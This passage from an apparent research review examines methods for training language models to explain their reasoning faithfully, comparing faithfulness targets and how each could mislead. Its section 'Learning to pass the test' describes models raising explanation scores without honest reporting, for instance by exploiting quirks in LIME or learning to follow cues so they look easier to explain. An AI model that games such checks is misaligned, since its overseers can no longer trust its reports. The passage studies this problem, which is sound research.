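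Sun, Wang and colleagues recommend parametric faithfulness as the more reliable target. They also found that the two kinds of training work in largely separate ways. Contextual training made the reasoning and the answer more consistent with each other and reduced arguments made up afterwards to justify the answer. Parametric training made the reasoning include more of the facts it rests on. That clearly helps when the answer depends on those facts. It is less clear that it would help with the post about hiring standards, where the difficulty is what a sentence implies and there may be no missing fact to state.

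### Learning to pass the test

A model can improve its score without reporting its reasons any better. The crudest way is to repeat the whole input, as Siegel and colleagues noticed in tests that insert words. The newer methods mostly guard against this. The G-mean penalizes false claims of influence, and Doi and colleagues limited explanations to one word. A model can still raise its score in subtler ways.

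To check whether their model had learned a fixed trick, Doi and colleagues looked at the words it named most often. After training on the sentiment of tweets, it named words such as "hate", "love" and "not", and after training on news topics, it named "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks". They take this as a sign that the model adapts to the task. The result rules out a memorised list, but the model could still be using common sense to guess the words, since a person guessing which word makes a story political would probably also say "Iraq".

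Admoni and colleagues give a different reason to think the model did not exploit noise in LIME. They trained only on rank correlation, yet cosine similarity also improved, and they argue that exploiting noise would have lowered it. This argument is weak because both scores compare the same LIME estimates, so a model that had learned to exploit a quirk of LIME could raise both. The improvement did not transfer to the other attribution method, which is stronger evidence and suggests that the model did exploit LIME.

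Counterfactual simulation training can also change a model's behaviour to fit its reasons. Hase and Potts give extra weight to examples where the reasoning corrected the simulator's prediction. In most of these the cue changed the answer, so the extra weight also trains the model to follow cues. They chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in the larger models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase it. A moderation model trained this way could become easier to explain because it follows colleagues' remarks more often.

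In that method, the reasoning also comes before the answer, which makes success harder to interpret. Once the model has written that it will adjust its response to the user's view, those words help produce the answer "no". The statement is then true, but perhaps because training replaced an unstated influence with a written decision. For someone monitoring the model, this may be just as good, or better. It would not help when the model chooses a label first and explains it afterwards, the order Sap and colleagues used in their frames.

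In the two attribution-based studies, Doi and colleagues leave open whether their explanations help people predict the model, and Admoni and colleagues leave open whether users benefit from a higher correlation. A stricter test would be to train the word classifier with each method and then ask it to explain its prediction for "we are delighted to hire more women". The rank-correlation target, like CC-SHAP, could reward a false explanation that draws on the right two words. The simulation target would favour the faithful reason, because only an observer who knew the rule would expect the model to flag that post. In principle, that makes simulation the best of these targets for the moderator's purpose, but on questions without a planted cue it has so far produced only the 2-point gain.
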